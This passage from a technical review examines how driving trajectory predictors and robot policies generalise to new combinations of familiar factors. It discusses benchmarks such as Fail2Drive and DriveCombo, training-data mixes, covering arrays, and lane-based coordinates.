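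The score combines measures such as hard acceleration, short following distances and short times to collision, and also covers dangers that a driver avoided. For each road user, the program works out what would have happened if that road user had kept its speed and followed its lane without reacting to anyone, as a distracted driver might. If a car brakes early for a cyclist, the recorded scene looks harmless, but the version without braking ends in a near miss and receives a high score.

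They compared this split with a random one and with one that withheld whole clusters of similar scenes. The *collision rate* is the average number of other road users whose true paths a predicted path runs into. For MTR, the results were:

| Scenes withheld | ADE, familiar scenes | ADE, withheld scenes | Collision rate, familiar scenes | Collision rate, withheld scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.062 | 0.061 |
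| Clusters of similar scenes | 0.69 m | 0.71 m | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Highest safety scores | 0.72 m | 0.74 m | 0.044 | **0.100** |

In the scenes with the highest safety scores, the position error rose by 2 centimetres and the final error stayed at 1.59 metres, but the collision rate rose by 127%. Some of that increase comes from the scenes themselves, since even the recorded paths overlapped more often there (0.017, compared with 0.005). After subtracting these overlaps, the collision rate still more than doubled, from 0.039 to 0.083. The rate for an older predictor, A-VRNN, rose by a similar amount, 136%.

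A forecast error of the same size can cause a collision in one scene but not in another. A small rise in average displacement error (ADE) in a test of combinations is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is safe to use, and LongComp doesn't report collision rates.

In SafeShift, Stoler and colleagues also tried to reduce the collisions. They gave more weight in training to road users with high safety scores, supplied part of the score as an input, and rewarded the model for preferring candidates that didn't collide. The collision rate fell by 14% for MTR and 6% for A-VRNN, but MTR's ADE worsened from 0.74 to 0.89 metres. Adding positions in lane coordinates as an input had almost no effect for MTR and slightly increased collisions for A-VRNN. Stoler and colleagues suspect that lane coordinates don't suit cyclists and pedestrians, who are often not in a lane.

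This split tests extrapolation to more dangerous scenes. It doesn't test combinations, because a single extreme value, such as a very short following distance, can give a scene a high score, and the parts of a dangerous scene may not occur separately in training.

### Driving models in unfamiliar simulated situations

Simulators let researchers change one part of a scene and keep the rest the same. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) did this in *Fail2Drive*, a benchmark for models that drive the car themselves. It has 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one has a familiar situation and the other has one of 17 kinds of changed situation that CARLA doesn't normally include.

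All seven learned models did worse on the changed routes, with success rates on average 22.8% lower than on the familiar routes. The success rate of TransFuser++, the best model on the changed routes, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended a rule-based driver, which had full access to the simulator's data, to cover the new situations. It succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were solvable.

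The size of the drop depended on what the car had to do. For the four models with the best scores on familiar routes, the combined score for driving quality and success changed as follows:

| Type of change | Example | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant objects | Construction site in another lane | −4.4% |
| Unfamiliar reason to slow down | Animal crossing the road | −7.2% |
| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | Construction site without its warning sign | −33.6% |
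| Unfamiliar behaviour required | Waiting at a completely blocked road | −53.6% |

Most of these situations contain something new in itself, such as an animal or a wall printed with a photograph of a road, so a model could fail them even if it combined familiar things perfectly. All four models failed completely on the wall.

A few routes come much closer to the combined scenario. In one, a pedestrian crosses the road while the car is passing a construction site. In training, the models had passed construction sites and had stopped for pedestrians, but had never had to stop while passing a site. This is the same kind of gap as a lead vehicle on a bend. The published results group this route with the wall and the blocked road in the last row of the table, so its own effect isn't known. The matching route has the construction site without the pedestrian. A complete comparison would also need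 a route with the pedestrian and no construction site, to show how much harder the pedestrian alone makes the drive.

In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles ignore the right of way. In another test, an ordinary car did so, and two of the four models, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, had noticeably more collisions. Ordinary cars and the manoeuvre were both familiar, but they had never occurred together. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to associate this behaviour only with emergency vehicles.

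The ability to follow vehicles also failed to transfer to following pedestrians. SimLingo scored 98.5 on an empty route but 19.7 when a group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead of the car, and it collided with them in 87% of cases. Its text descriptions of its own driving often included a car or a cyclist that wasn't there. Some of the drop in score may come from the extra difficulty of having anyone in the lane.

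The construction sites give the clearest evidence of shortcuts. In CARLA, a site normally has a warning sign and cones, so either is enough to recognise it. TransFuser++ dropped from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing, and PlanT 2.0 dropped from 100 to 0 when only the sign remained. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, so a failure to detect the sign can't explain its drop. VectorNet also received exact geometry and still failed, so better sensors alone are unlikely to solve this kind of problem.

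In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested models that steer from camera images in a simulator built on recorded drives. The basic training set contained only rural roads in summer, in dry weather, by day and with cars as the other road users. The tests changed one, two or three of these factors at once.

Among single changes, switching to urban roads or to night caused the largest drops, about 31% each. Moderate rain caused a drop of about 7%. When several changes were combined, their effects didn't simply add up. Some partly cancelled out, while changing the season and the time of day together was especially harmful. Measuring each change separately was therefore not enough to calculate the effect of a combination.

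But the training data included no night or winter driving, so this isn't a pure test of combinations. A pure test would train the models on summer nights and winter days and keep winter nights for testing. Success also depended on the type of model. Averaged over all the changed environments, the success rate was 57.2% for a vision transformer trained from scratch and between 84.0% and 88.5% for ones that used image features from large pretrained models. The data used for pretraining probably included many pictures of night and snow, so some of the changes may not have been new to these models.

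### Several traffic rules at once

Some driving systems use language models that also process images, and these can be tested on combinations of traffic rules. To build the *DriveCombo* benchmark, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split rules from the official driving manuals and traffic codes of five countries into single instructions, such as yielding to an emergency vehicle with its lights flashing. They paired rules about the same kind of action, checked that both rules in a pair could apply at once, and built matching scenes in CARLA. The benchmark has about 70,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four images and four possible answers.

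The questions have five levels. Scores are the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight open models and six proprietary ones, with the best overall model in the last column:

| Level | Rules that apply | Open models | Proprietary models | GPT-5 pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 67.8 | 81.7 | 86.9 |
| 2 | Two about fixed things, such as signs | 63.0 | 76.2 | 83.7 |
| 3 | Two about other road users | 59.0 | 69.6 | 72.1 |
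| 4 | One of each kind | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| 5 | Two that conflict | 32.7 | 40.3 | 44.2 |

Guessing would score 25%, and thirty human drivers scored over 98% on a sample of 100 questions from each level. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Most of the decline from level 1 to level 4 could come from having more chances to make a mistake, so the decline alone doesn't show a problem with combining rules. If GPT-5 pro handles a single rule correctly 86.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it should get two rules right about 75.5% of the time and five rules right about 49.6% of the time. It actually scored 69.8% to 83.7% with two rules, and 55% to 61% with five rules on questions where the rules didn't conflict. These estimates are crude because a model can sometimes find the right answer by elimination.

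No model reached 45% on questions where rules conflict. These questions also require knowing which rules take priority. For example, pedestrian safety comes before traffic lights, which come before signs. Ma and colleagues also designed the conflict questions to be ambiguous, with instructions to write borderline conditions and correct answers that are "counterintuitive but reasonable." The low scores may therefore reflect missing knowledge and deliberately hard questions as much as difficulty combining familiar rules. Replacing the images with written descriptions raised GPT-5 pro's score only to 47.4%, so poor vision explains little of the failure.

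The fine-tuning tests don't withhold combinations either. Ma and colleagues trained five open models on all the single rules and 80% of the driving questions, which covered both single and combined rules, then tested them on the other 20%. With step-by-step reasoning and access to the rule books, the best model reached 60.2% on conflicting rules, up from 35.0%. Training only on level 1 and testing on levels 2 to 4 would be much closer to training on ACC and LK drives and testing on the combined scenario.

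Ma and colleagues also turned some of the scenes into driving tests for two models that control a car. On 15 short routes, UniAD's driving score was 27.6, compared with 45.8 on the Bench2Drive benchmark, and VAD's was 26.7, compared with 42.4. The two sets of routes differ in more than the number of rules, unlike the matched pairs in Fail2Drive, so the comparison doesn't show that the combinations lowered the scores. Each model completed only two of the 15 routes successfully, which is too few to compare their success rates with those on Bench2Drive.

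## Which data close the gap

Adding a small number of training drives that have both a bend and a lead vehicle can greatly reduce the error on the combined scenario. Winkelmann and colleagues added 200 such drives to 2,000 adaptive cruise control (ACC) drives and 2,000 lane keeping (LK) drives, and VectorNet's average displacement error (ADE) on the combined scenario fell from 4.69 to 0.83 metres.

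### What the combined drives add and what the separate ones add

| ACC drives | LK drives | Combined drives | ADE on combined drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 4.69 m |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 0.83 m |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.60 m |
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 1.13 m |
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0.52 m |

Training on 200 combined drives alone gave a far lower error on the combined scenario than training on 4,000 separate drives. The switching rule (drive straight whenever there is a lead vehicle) is wrong on every combined drive with a real bend, so training on these drives pushes the network away from it. This correction accounts for most of the improvement, because the error already falls to 1.13 metres without any separate drives.

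The separate drives then reduce the error from 1.13 to 0.83 metres. Two hundred drives give the network few examples of how a car follows each shape of lane and reacts to each kind of braking. The ACC and LK drives add thousands more, which the network can use once it no longer associates lead vehicles with straight roads.

We can estimate the size of this second effect by comparing it with training on combined drives alone, where the error is 1.13 metres for 200 drives and 0.52 metres for 2,000. If the error follows a power law between those two points, reaching 0.83 metres would take about 500 combined drives, so the 4,000 separate drives replaced roughly 300 combined ones. This estimate is crude because it relies on two points with one training run each. The separate drives are useful to engineers who already have them, but it isn't worth simulating 4,000 of them to avoid simulating 300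 combined drives.

With 2,000 combined drives in the training data, adding drives from the separate scenarios no longer improves predictions for the combined scenario (the error is 0.60 metres with them and 0.52 without, a difference that could be chance). The LK drives are still needed for predicting motion on empty bends, where a model trained only on combined drives fails badly.

### A mix that did worse than either half

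A model trained on 2,000 LK drives and 2,000 combined drives did surprisingly badly, with an ADE of 0.97 metres on LK drives and 1.73 metres on combined ones. Training on each half alone gave 0.40 and 0.52 metres respectively. The model trained on both even did worse on combined drives than the model trained on only 200 of them. With 3,000 drives of each kind, the errors fell to 0.46 and 0.54 metres.

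Winkelmann and colleagues take this to mean that these two scenarios need 3,000 drives each. The scenarios could conflict, since a network can predict combined drives by copying the lead vehicle's track but has to use the lanes on LK drives. But a shortage of information can't explain the errors, because each half of the mix was enough for its own scenario. Adding 2,000 ACC drives to the same mix also reduced the errors, to 0.42 metres on LK drives and 0.60 metres on combined ones, although ACC drives contain no bends.

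A bad training run would explain all of this. The amount of training might too, if every run makes the same number of passes through its data, because larger datasets then get more updates. However, the other mixes of about 4,000 drives trained without trouble. Repeating the run from different random starting values would probably settle the question. Until someone does that, 3,000 is a poor basis for planning a dataset.

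The model trained on the larger version of this mix had an ADE of 0.45 metres on ACC drives, which the mix did not include, so two kinds of drives were enough for all three scenarios.

### Mixes that the experiment left out

Winkelmann and colleagues did not test any number of combined drives between 0 and 200, so we don't know whether 20 would have been enough. A single combined drive logically refutes the switching rule, but a network trained on only a few can keep the rule and memorise those drives as exceptions.

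To estimate roughly how strongly training would counteract the wrong rule, suppose the network still has an error of 4.69 metres on combined drives and 0.4 metres on the 4,000 others, and training penalises the squared error. Then 200 combined drives would account for 87% of the total penalty, 20 drives for 41%, and 2 drives for 6%. Even 20 drives would substantially affect training, but the network might reduce the penalty by memorising them, and they would include only a few of the possible bends and braking manoeuvres.

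Engineers could also try to break the correlation by adding drives that never show one car following another around a bend. Of the three wrong rules that matter here, ACC and LK data allow the first two, and combined data allow the third. The table is inferred from these rules, because the experiment included only the last of these additions.

| Drives added to ACC and LK | "A vehicle ahead means a straight path" | "A bend means constant speed" | "Copy the track of the vehicle ahead" |
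|---|---|---|---|
| More ACC and LK drives | Still fits | Still fits | Still fits |
| Empty bends driven at changing speed | Still fits | **Ruled out** | Still fits |
| Straight road, the vehicle ahead turns off | Still fits | Still fits | **Ruled out** |
| Bend, the vehicle ahead leaves it at a junction | **Ruled out** | Still fits | **Ruled out** |
| Combined drives | **Ruled out** | **Ruled out** | Still fits |

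A drive in which the vehicle ahead turns off helps with the combined scenario only if the turn-off is on a bend and the ego vehicle stays on the curved road. On a straight road, the ego vehicle still drives straight with a vehicle ahead of it. Together with drives through empty bends at changing speed, turn-offs on bends would rule out all three wrong rules. They would also give VectorNet examples of vehicles that are ahead but off to one side, which ACC drives never contain.

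Examples of empty bends driven at changing speed help only if the model's input shows why the speed changes. VectorNet receives the ego vehicle's starting speed but no information about causes such as a lower speed limit further on. Without that information, the slowdown is noise, and the network would learn to predict an average. Experiments with image generators suggest that missing causes seriously harm performance. When Farid and colleagues hid each factor from the model in 10% of training cases, it typically failed on new combinations, even when every factor was specified at generation.

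Engineers with a simulator have little reason to do this, since they can simulate the combined drives directly. It would be more useful for recorded traffic, where the combination may be rare or too dangerous to stage. Results on the LongComp benchmark are slightly encouraging. The situations in its withheld pairs still appeared in training with half of their partners, and errors on the new pairs rose only modestly.

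### Sampling designs for several factors

With two factors, it's easy to find the empty cell and fill it. Five factors with four levels each give 1,024 cells, so someone has to choose which ones to fill.

Robotics researchers face the same choice when they record people steering a robot arm, because every change of table height or object takes work. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024; not the Gao who led the VectorNet work) compared several designs for such data in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*. They measured effort in *factor changes*. Swapping one object counts as one change, and setting up a completely new scene with five factors counts as five.

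The *full grid* includes every combination, and a *random* design picks whole combinations at random. A one-factor-at-a-time design, called *L* for its shape on a grid, returns each factor to its baseline before varying the next. A *diagonal* design changes every factor at each step and never uses a level twice. A *stair* design changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes.

We can compare them by counting pairs of levels, such as a sharp bend with hard braking. Five factors form ten pairs, and each of these has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, which makes 160 in total.

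| Design | Cases | Factor changes | Pairs of levels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 1,024 | over 1,000 | 160 |
| Random, 16 cases | 16 | 80 | about 103 |
| One factor at a time (L) | 16 | 20 | 70 |
| Diagonal | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| Stair | 16 | 20 | 70 |

One-factor-at-a-time data and the stair need the same number of cases and cover the same number of pairs, but only the stair covers pairs in which both factors depart from the baseline. There are 90 such pairs, and the stair covers 50 of them.

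For road and traffic, a stair starts with an empty straight road, adds a bend, and then adds a lead vehicle while keeping the bend, so its third case is the combined scenario. The ACC and LK drives, by contrast, are one-factor-at-a-time data. They also form a diagonal, because the ACC drives always have a lead vehicle on a straight road and the LK drives always have a bend on an empty road.

### How the designs performed on robots

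Gao and colleagues first trained simulated robots to pick up and place an object and to open a door. They varied the object's position and texture, the table's texture, the camera's position and the distracting objects nearby, with ten values for each. When only two factors varied, robots trained on one-factor-at-a-time, diagonal or stair data all did well. With 20 factor changes, they did nearly as well as robots trained on the full grid, which needed 100 changes. At equal effort, they generally did better than robots trained on random samples.

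So training on separate factors can succeed, even with an ordinary neural network. But when all five factors varied, only the stair did substantially better than random sampling.

They then trained a real robot arm to put a fork into a container, varying five factors at four levels each and giving ten demonstrations for each of 16 cases. The table gives the results for a robot trained on data that varied one factor at a time and tested on new pairs of levels, and for a robot whose 160 demonstrations all showed the baseline.

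| Demonstrations | Other robot data in training | Success on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | Yes | 59 of 90 |
| One factor at a time | No | 28 of 90 |
| Baseline only | Yes | 22 of 90 |

The other data came from BridgeData V2, a large collection of robot demonstrations on many tasks. Neither source was enough on its own. On a subset of the pairs, the robot trained with BridgeData succeeded in 15 of 27 trials, while robots that instead used image features from one of two pretrained vision models succeeded in only 2 and 0.

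Success also depended on which factors changed together. The robot succeeded in 8 of 9 trials when the type of fork and the table's texture both changed, but in only 2 of 9 when the fork's position and the table's height both changed. Gao and colleagues suggest that factors that change the required movement interact in more complicated ways than factors that change only the camera image. A robot can learn to ignore the table's texture, but it has to combine position and height into a grasp it has never performed.

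Driving round a bend behind another car is more like the second case, since both the road and the traffic change what the car must do. This may partly explain why VectorNet did so badly when trained on data that would have been adequate for some pairs of robot factors. BridgeData's contribution also suggests testing a predictor trained first on recorded traffic and then on the ACC and LK drives. But recorded traffic would include cars following one another round bends, so the experiment would no longer test training on separate scenarios alone.

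In two kitchens new to the robot, training on stair data together with BridgeData led to 31 successes in 40 trials, compared with 24 for one-factor-at-a-time data. Without BridgeData, the stair led to no successes and one-factor-at-a-time data led to 11. The number of trials is small, and the second comparison is a reason not to assume that the stair is the best design everywhere.

Varying the chosen factors can also create new shortcuts involving other factors. Gao and colleagues tested the robots with unfamiliar objects lying around, which none of the designs had varied on purpose. Without BridgeData, the robot trained on baseline demonstrations succeeded in all 15 trials, while the robot trained on stair data and the one trained on one-factor-at-a-time data each succeeded in 9. The researchers suspect that the varied data had introduced accidental correlations. Adding BridgeData raised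 both to 15 of 15.

### Deciding which factors deserve more data

These designs treat all factors alike, which wastes effort if a model already copes well with some of them. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate what more data on each factor would be worth. They take a one-factor-at-a-time dataset, remove the demonstrations for one factor, put them back in stages, and retrain the robot's model at each stage. Then they fit a curve to the success rates:

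$$\text{success} = 1 - a\,m^{b}, \qquad a > 0,\; b < 0$$

Here $m$ is the total number of demonstrations at that stage. A steep curve means more data on this factor should help, and a flat one means more data would add little. They extend each curve to the size of the planned dataset and spend the budget where the predicted gain is largest.

On five simulated tasks, 100 extra demonstrations chosen in this way gave an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 55.4% when every factor received an equal share. With 20 extra demonstrations, the averages were 54.9% and 48.1%. The drawback is that drawing the curves requires training and testing many models.

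Zha and colleagues collect only demonstrations that vary one factor. To draw a curve for two factors together, they pool the two single-factor sets. Applied to ACC and LK drives, their method could therefore never recommend collecting a combined drive. Engineers could still use it to tell when more ACC or LK drives would be a waste, because the error on a small set of combined test drives would stay the same however many went into training.

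A different approach looks for the shortcut first. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, trained robots that follow written instructions on data in which two factors always went together. A blue object might always be a star and a red one always a cup. They then asked for a blue cup when the table held only a blue star and a red cup, and watched which object the robot chose. If $N_1$ is the number of trials in which it followed the first factor and $N_2$ the number in which it followed the second, their measure of dominance is

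$$\frac{N_1 - N_2}{N_1 + N_2}$$

π0.5, a widely used model, scored 57% for colour against object type, meaning it followed the colour in about 79% of the trials that counted. Colour had the most influence, or tied for the most, in all six models, while the verb and the object's size usually had the least.

Qi and colleagues used this ranking to design training data. They started from a stair-like pattern and added cases in which the neglected factor stays fixed while the dominant one varies. Under equal budgets, their design matched or beat random and one-factor-at-a-time sampling in most settings, with gains of up to 15 percentage points when three factors varied. The one clear exception was the pairing of verb and size in π0.5, where random sampling reached 68% and their design 51%.

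The ACC and LK drives already provide such a test for road and traffic. Counting how often VectorNet's predictions on combined drives go straight, and how often they follow the bend but fail to brake, would show which factor dominates. If lead vehicles turn out to suppress the bend's effect on the predictions, the equivalent of Qi and colleagues' extra cases would be drives on one bend with many different lead vehicles.

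### Covering every pair

Software testers use *covering arrays* to include every pair of levels in very few cases. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, defines a covering array in a tutorial as a list of cases in which every combination of levels for any $t$ factors occurs at least once. With $t = 2$, the list contains every pair. An *orthogonal array* must also contain each combination equally often, and for some numbers of factors and levels no such array exists.

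An article for practitioners, Ministry of Testing's *Software testers unite*, gives an array for five factors with two levels each. It has six cases, while the full grid has 32. Here it is with driving factors filled in as an illustration:

| Case | Lead vehicle | Road | Light | Surface | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Straight | Night | Dry | Low |
| 2 | No | Curved | Day | Wet | High |
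| 3 | Yes | Straight | Day | Wet | Low |
| 4 | Yes | Curved | Night | Dry | High |
| 5 | Either | Curved | Day | Dry | Low |
| 6 | Either | Straight | Night | Wet | High |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their levels. Case 4 is the combined scenario, and adding a lead vehicle to case 5 gives a second example. Varying the same five factors one at a time would also take six cases (a baseline and one change to each factor), but none would have a lead vehicle on a bend.

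Covering every pair of levels from five factors with four levels each takes at least 16 cases, because any two factors have 16 combinations and each case can show only one of them. Sixteen are also enough. Each case is a cell in a 4 × 4 grid whose rows are the levels of the first factor and whose columns are the levels of the second. We fill in the third factor so that each of its levels occurs once in every row and every column, and do the same for the fourth and fifth. We can choose these three fillings so that any two of them, laid over each other, also show all 16 combinations. The 16 cells then cover each of the 160 pairs exactly once.

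This array has the same number of cases as one-factor-at-a-time data, which cover 70 pairs. But any two of its cases differ in four of the five factors, so working through them takes 65 factor changes instead of 20. For a robot in a kitchen, that could mean days of extra work. A driving simulator sets all the parameters anew for each run anyway, so covering the full set of pairs takes no extra work.

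#### Covering arrays in vehicle testing

NIST's *Autonomous Systems* recommends covering arrays for self-driving cars because ordinary testing is unlikely to include rare combinations. It cites a fatal crash in automated mode, which it attributes to a combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Studies of software have found that nearly all failures involve six factors or fewer, so NIST suggests covering combinations of five to seven. Covering only pairs would not be enough for a case like the crash. For example, the 16-case array above includes only one in sixteen of the possible four-factor combinations.

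In one of the driving studies that NIST lists, Klück and colleagues (2023) found that arrays covering every three-factor combination revealed every type of fault in their automated driving systems. Random and search-based testing missed some of these types in at least some experiments. In another, Gladisch and colleagues (2020) used the same idea to find gaps in an image dataset and work out what to collect next.

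That second use is the relevant one for training data. A test case needs to reveal a fault only once, but a network may need many examples of a pair before it stops treating those examples as exceptions. Each case in the array should therefore be a kind of drive, with many examples that vary in speeds, bends and distances.

#### Measuring what a training set lacks

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, measure how far a training set $S$ covers a test set $T$. Their measure is the share of pairs in the test set that never occur in training:

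$$\frac{\text{pairs in } T \text{ but not in } S}{\text{pairs in } T}$$

If we describe each drive only by road and traffic, the combined scenario has a single pair, "curved road with lead vehicle". This pair doesn't occur in the ACC and LK drives, so the measure is 1, its worst value. Counting single levels instead of pairs gives 0, because curved roads and lead vehicles both occur in training. Checking each factor separately would therefore have passed this dataset, even though the predictor trained on it failed on the combined scenario.

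Cody and colleagues tried the measure on handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing each image by its digit, whether the digit has a closed loop, how much ink it has, and a rough measure of its overall appearance. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the network recognised 76% of the images whose pairs all occurred in training and 51% of those with at least one new pair. At 45 degrees, it recognised 49% and 18%.

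These differences don't prove that new pairs cause the errors, since images with unusual pairs may be more distorted. The choice of factors also matters a lot. Without the measure of overall appearance, coverage no longer had any relation to accuracy. A table of pairs for driving data likewise depends on a good list of factors. For example, "curved road" may be too coarse if the lead vehicle appears only on gentle bends.

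### Whether sheer scale is enough

In ordinary traffic, recording more data usually captures more combinations. If one drive in twenty shows a car following another round a bend, then 4,000 randomly recorded drives include about 200 examples, the number that nearly closed the gap in the simulation. A combination that occurs once in 10,000 drives would need two million drives to produce as many. Recording more drives therefore covers common combinations without anyone planning for them, but it's an inefficient way to obtain rare ones.

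More examples of the same few cases may not help much. In the five-factor robot simulations, Gao and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 while keeping the number of factor changes at 50. Only the stair strategy benefited significantly. A robot trained only on the baseline scene improved little.

The larger of two datasets can be the worse one to train on, so size alone is a poor guide. Workshop slides published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describe models that detect aeroplanes in images of California. A model trained on 21,151 images from the south did worse when applied to the north, but one trained on 10,849 images from the north did not do worse in the south. The slides compare this result with the pairs of image features that occur in one region but not the other, a comparison taken from *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*,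 by Lanus, Freeman and colleagues. Two datasets can't establish a general rule.

Farid and colleagues link the benefit of scale in image generators to diversity in the data. A model that isn't given the factors can infer them from the data only if they occur in overlapping combinations.

There is little evidence from driving itself. Jeon and colleagues found that removing other vehicles hurt their driving models less when the models had trained on more data, which suggests that scale weakens some shortcuts. But their data came from recorded traffic, where more scenes also means more kinds of scenes, so the result doesn't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

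### Generated combinations

Generated data might supply combinations that are rare on the road. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CompoSIA, a system that produces driving videos from three separate inputs. These are the positions and movements of the objects in the scene, a picture of what an object should look like, and the ego vehicle's motion. A user can change one and keep the others, for instance by turning a harmless car into a truck that cuts in.

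The generator's training data also contained a correlation between inputs. When other vehicles drift backwards in the picture, the ego vehicle is usually moving forward, so the network could infer the ego vehicle's motion from the other vehicles and neglect the input that specifies it. To prevent this, Zhan and colleagues gave the network only the ego vehicle's motion in 60% of cases, all three inputs in 30%, and none in 10%, so it never received the other objects' positions without the ego vehicle's motion.

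Driving planners' average collision rate over three seconds rose by 173% when they were tested on the edited scenes. This shows that unusual combinations of ordinary elements make hard tests, but not that training a predictor on such scenes would improve its forecasts.

*ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does name training data as one use for a similar system, which lets users move the vehicles in a recorded scene and then renders a realistic video of the result. The main difficulty, it notes, is that no true recording exists for an edited scene. Its solution is a second network that compares generated vehicles and rewards the more realistic-looking ones. This improves how the vehicles look, but a motion predictor needs to learn how drivers behave. If a user places a braking truck on a bend, someone still has to decide how the car behind it would respond, and a wrong answer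 would go into the training data as if it were true.

This problem didn't arise in the 2023 experiment, because the simulator's controllers determined the ego vehicle's response. The 200 combined drives were generated, and training on them clearly improved the predictions, but the same controllers drove the test cars. The equivalent test for real traffic would take a training set that lacks a combination, add generated drives with that combination, then measure the error on recorded drives that have it.

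## Building the separation of path and speed into the model

When engineers have no combined drives, they can change the model so that it is less likely to learn a wrong rule from separate drives. One way is to build in the formula $p(t) = \gamma(s(t))$, where the road determines the path $\gamma$ and the speed determines the distance travelled $s$. Winkelmann and colleagues proposed a similar change as future work, adding a dynamics model so that the predictor forecasts speed and steering explicitly and can't produce physically impossible motion. A brief literature search found no later test of such a model on ACC and LK drives, so the evidence comes from predictors built for other purposes.

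### Measuring along the lane

Lane-based coordinates, or *Frenet coordinates*, describe a position by the distance $s$ along the lane's centre line and the sideways offset $d$ from it. A predictor can convert the scene to these coordinates, forecast $s$ and $d$, and convert the forecast back.

For example, suppose a lane runs straight from (0, 0) to (30, 0), then bends left and runs straight to (78, 14). Each metre along the second stretch goes 0.96 metres forward and 0.28 metres sideways. A car at (48.92, 6.56) is 18.92 metres forward of the bend and 6.56 metres to the side of it, so

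$$s = 30 + (18.92 \times 0.96 + 6.56 \times 0.28) = 50 \text{ metres}$$

$$d = 6.56 \times 0.96 - 18.92 \times 0.28 = 1 \text{ metre}$$

If the car keeps its offset and travels at 10 metres per second, one second later it will be at $s = 60$ and $d = 1$. To convert this back, we go 30 metres along the second stretch to (58.8, 8.4) and then 1 metre to the left, which gives (58.52, 9.36). The car has moved 2.8 metres sideways, but the model only had to predict 10 more metres at the same offset.

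In these coordinates, the three kinds of drives look much more alike:

| Drive | Offset from the lane | Distance along the lane |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | About zero | Depends on the lead vehicle |
| LK | About zero | Grows at constant speed |
| Combined | About zero | Depends on the lead vehicle |

In this form, the ACC and LK training drives contain only offsets near zero, so the model will probably predict an offset near zero on a combined drive too. That keeps the predicted car on the bend. The lead vehicle's positions need the same conversion, because otherwise that vehicle would still appear off to one side.

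The model could still learn that a bend means constant speed if its input includes the shape of the lane. Without that input, a combined drive looks the same to the model as an ACC drive. Leaving out the lane shape would do little harm in the simulation, where the driver ignores bends when choosing a speed. However, the program would have to smooth the lanes first, because the simulator randomly shifts each point on the centre line sideways by up to half a metre.

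### Results on unfamiliar roads

Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, tested this conversion on recorded traffic. Their program picks the centre line that best matches the position and shape of the vehicle's past track. They sorted the Argoverse scenes into ten groups using 21 features, such as how sharply the lane turns, then trained five predictors on seven groups and tested them on the other three. The table gives the minADE over six candidates, in metres:

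| Predictor | Familiar groups, original | Familiar groups, lane coordinates | New groups, original | New groups, lane coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN + map | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.97 | 1.00 |
| LSTM + map | 2.09 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 2.11 |
| WIMP | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| LaneGCN | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| HiVT | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

For the three strongest predictors (the bottom rows), the error was 7% to 12% higher on new groups than on familiar ones. Converting to lane coordinates reduced this gap to about 1.6%. The conversion slightly increased most errors on familiar roads, which Ye and colleagues attribute to ignoring details specific to those roads.

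This tests new road shapes, so it resembles training VectorNet on ACC drives alone and testing it on bends. It doesn't isolate new combinations of familiar roads and traffic, but it shows that a predictor can transfer much of what it has learned about driving to a differently shaped road if it doesn't have to learn the geometry.

Lane coordinates didn't help in the SafeShift study, but SafeShift added them as an extra input, which a network can ignore. Ye and colleagues instead replaced the original coordinates with lane coordinates.

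Other predictors build in the separation more directly. *PBP* (2023) first scores the possible paths, then predicts distance along the selected paths and offset from them. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) comes closer to $\gamma(s(t))$. Its network constructs a path from the left and right boundaries of the permitted driving area, and a separate acceleration profile determines how fast the vehicle moves along it. The design is meant to generalise to unfamiliar road layouts, but an unfamiliar layout does not necessarily involve a new pairing of road and traffic.

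### Adding a dynamics layer

A *dynamics layer* makes a network predict how the driver controls the car, and then calculates the positions from that. *TPK* (2025) explains the usual version, in which the network outputs acceleration and steering angle. The layer often uses the *bicycle model*, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel. With heading $\theta$, speed $v$, steering angle $\delta$, acceleration $a$ and wheelbase $L$, the equations are

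$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \quad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \quad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L}, \quad \dot{v} = a$$

A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The layer adds up these changes over small time steps to get the trajectory, so the car can't jump sideways or turn on the spot.

At a fixed steering angle, the car follows a circle of radius $L/\tan\delta$ at any speed, so steering determines the path and acceleration determines the progress along it. This separation disappears if the network predicts the turning rate $\dot{\theta}$ directly, because an error in speed would then also change the path. For example, a car turning at 0.048 radians per second follows a circle with a radius of 250 metres at 12 metres per second, but 167 metres at 8 metres per second.

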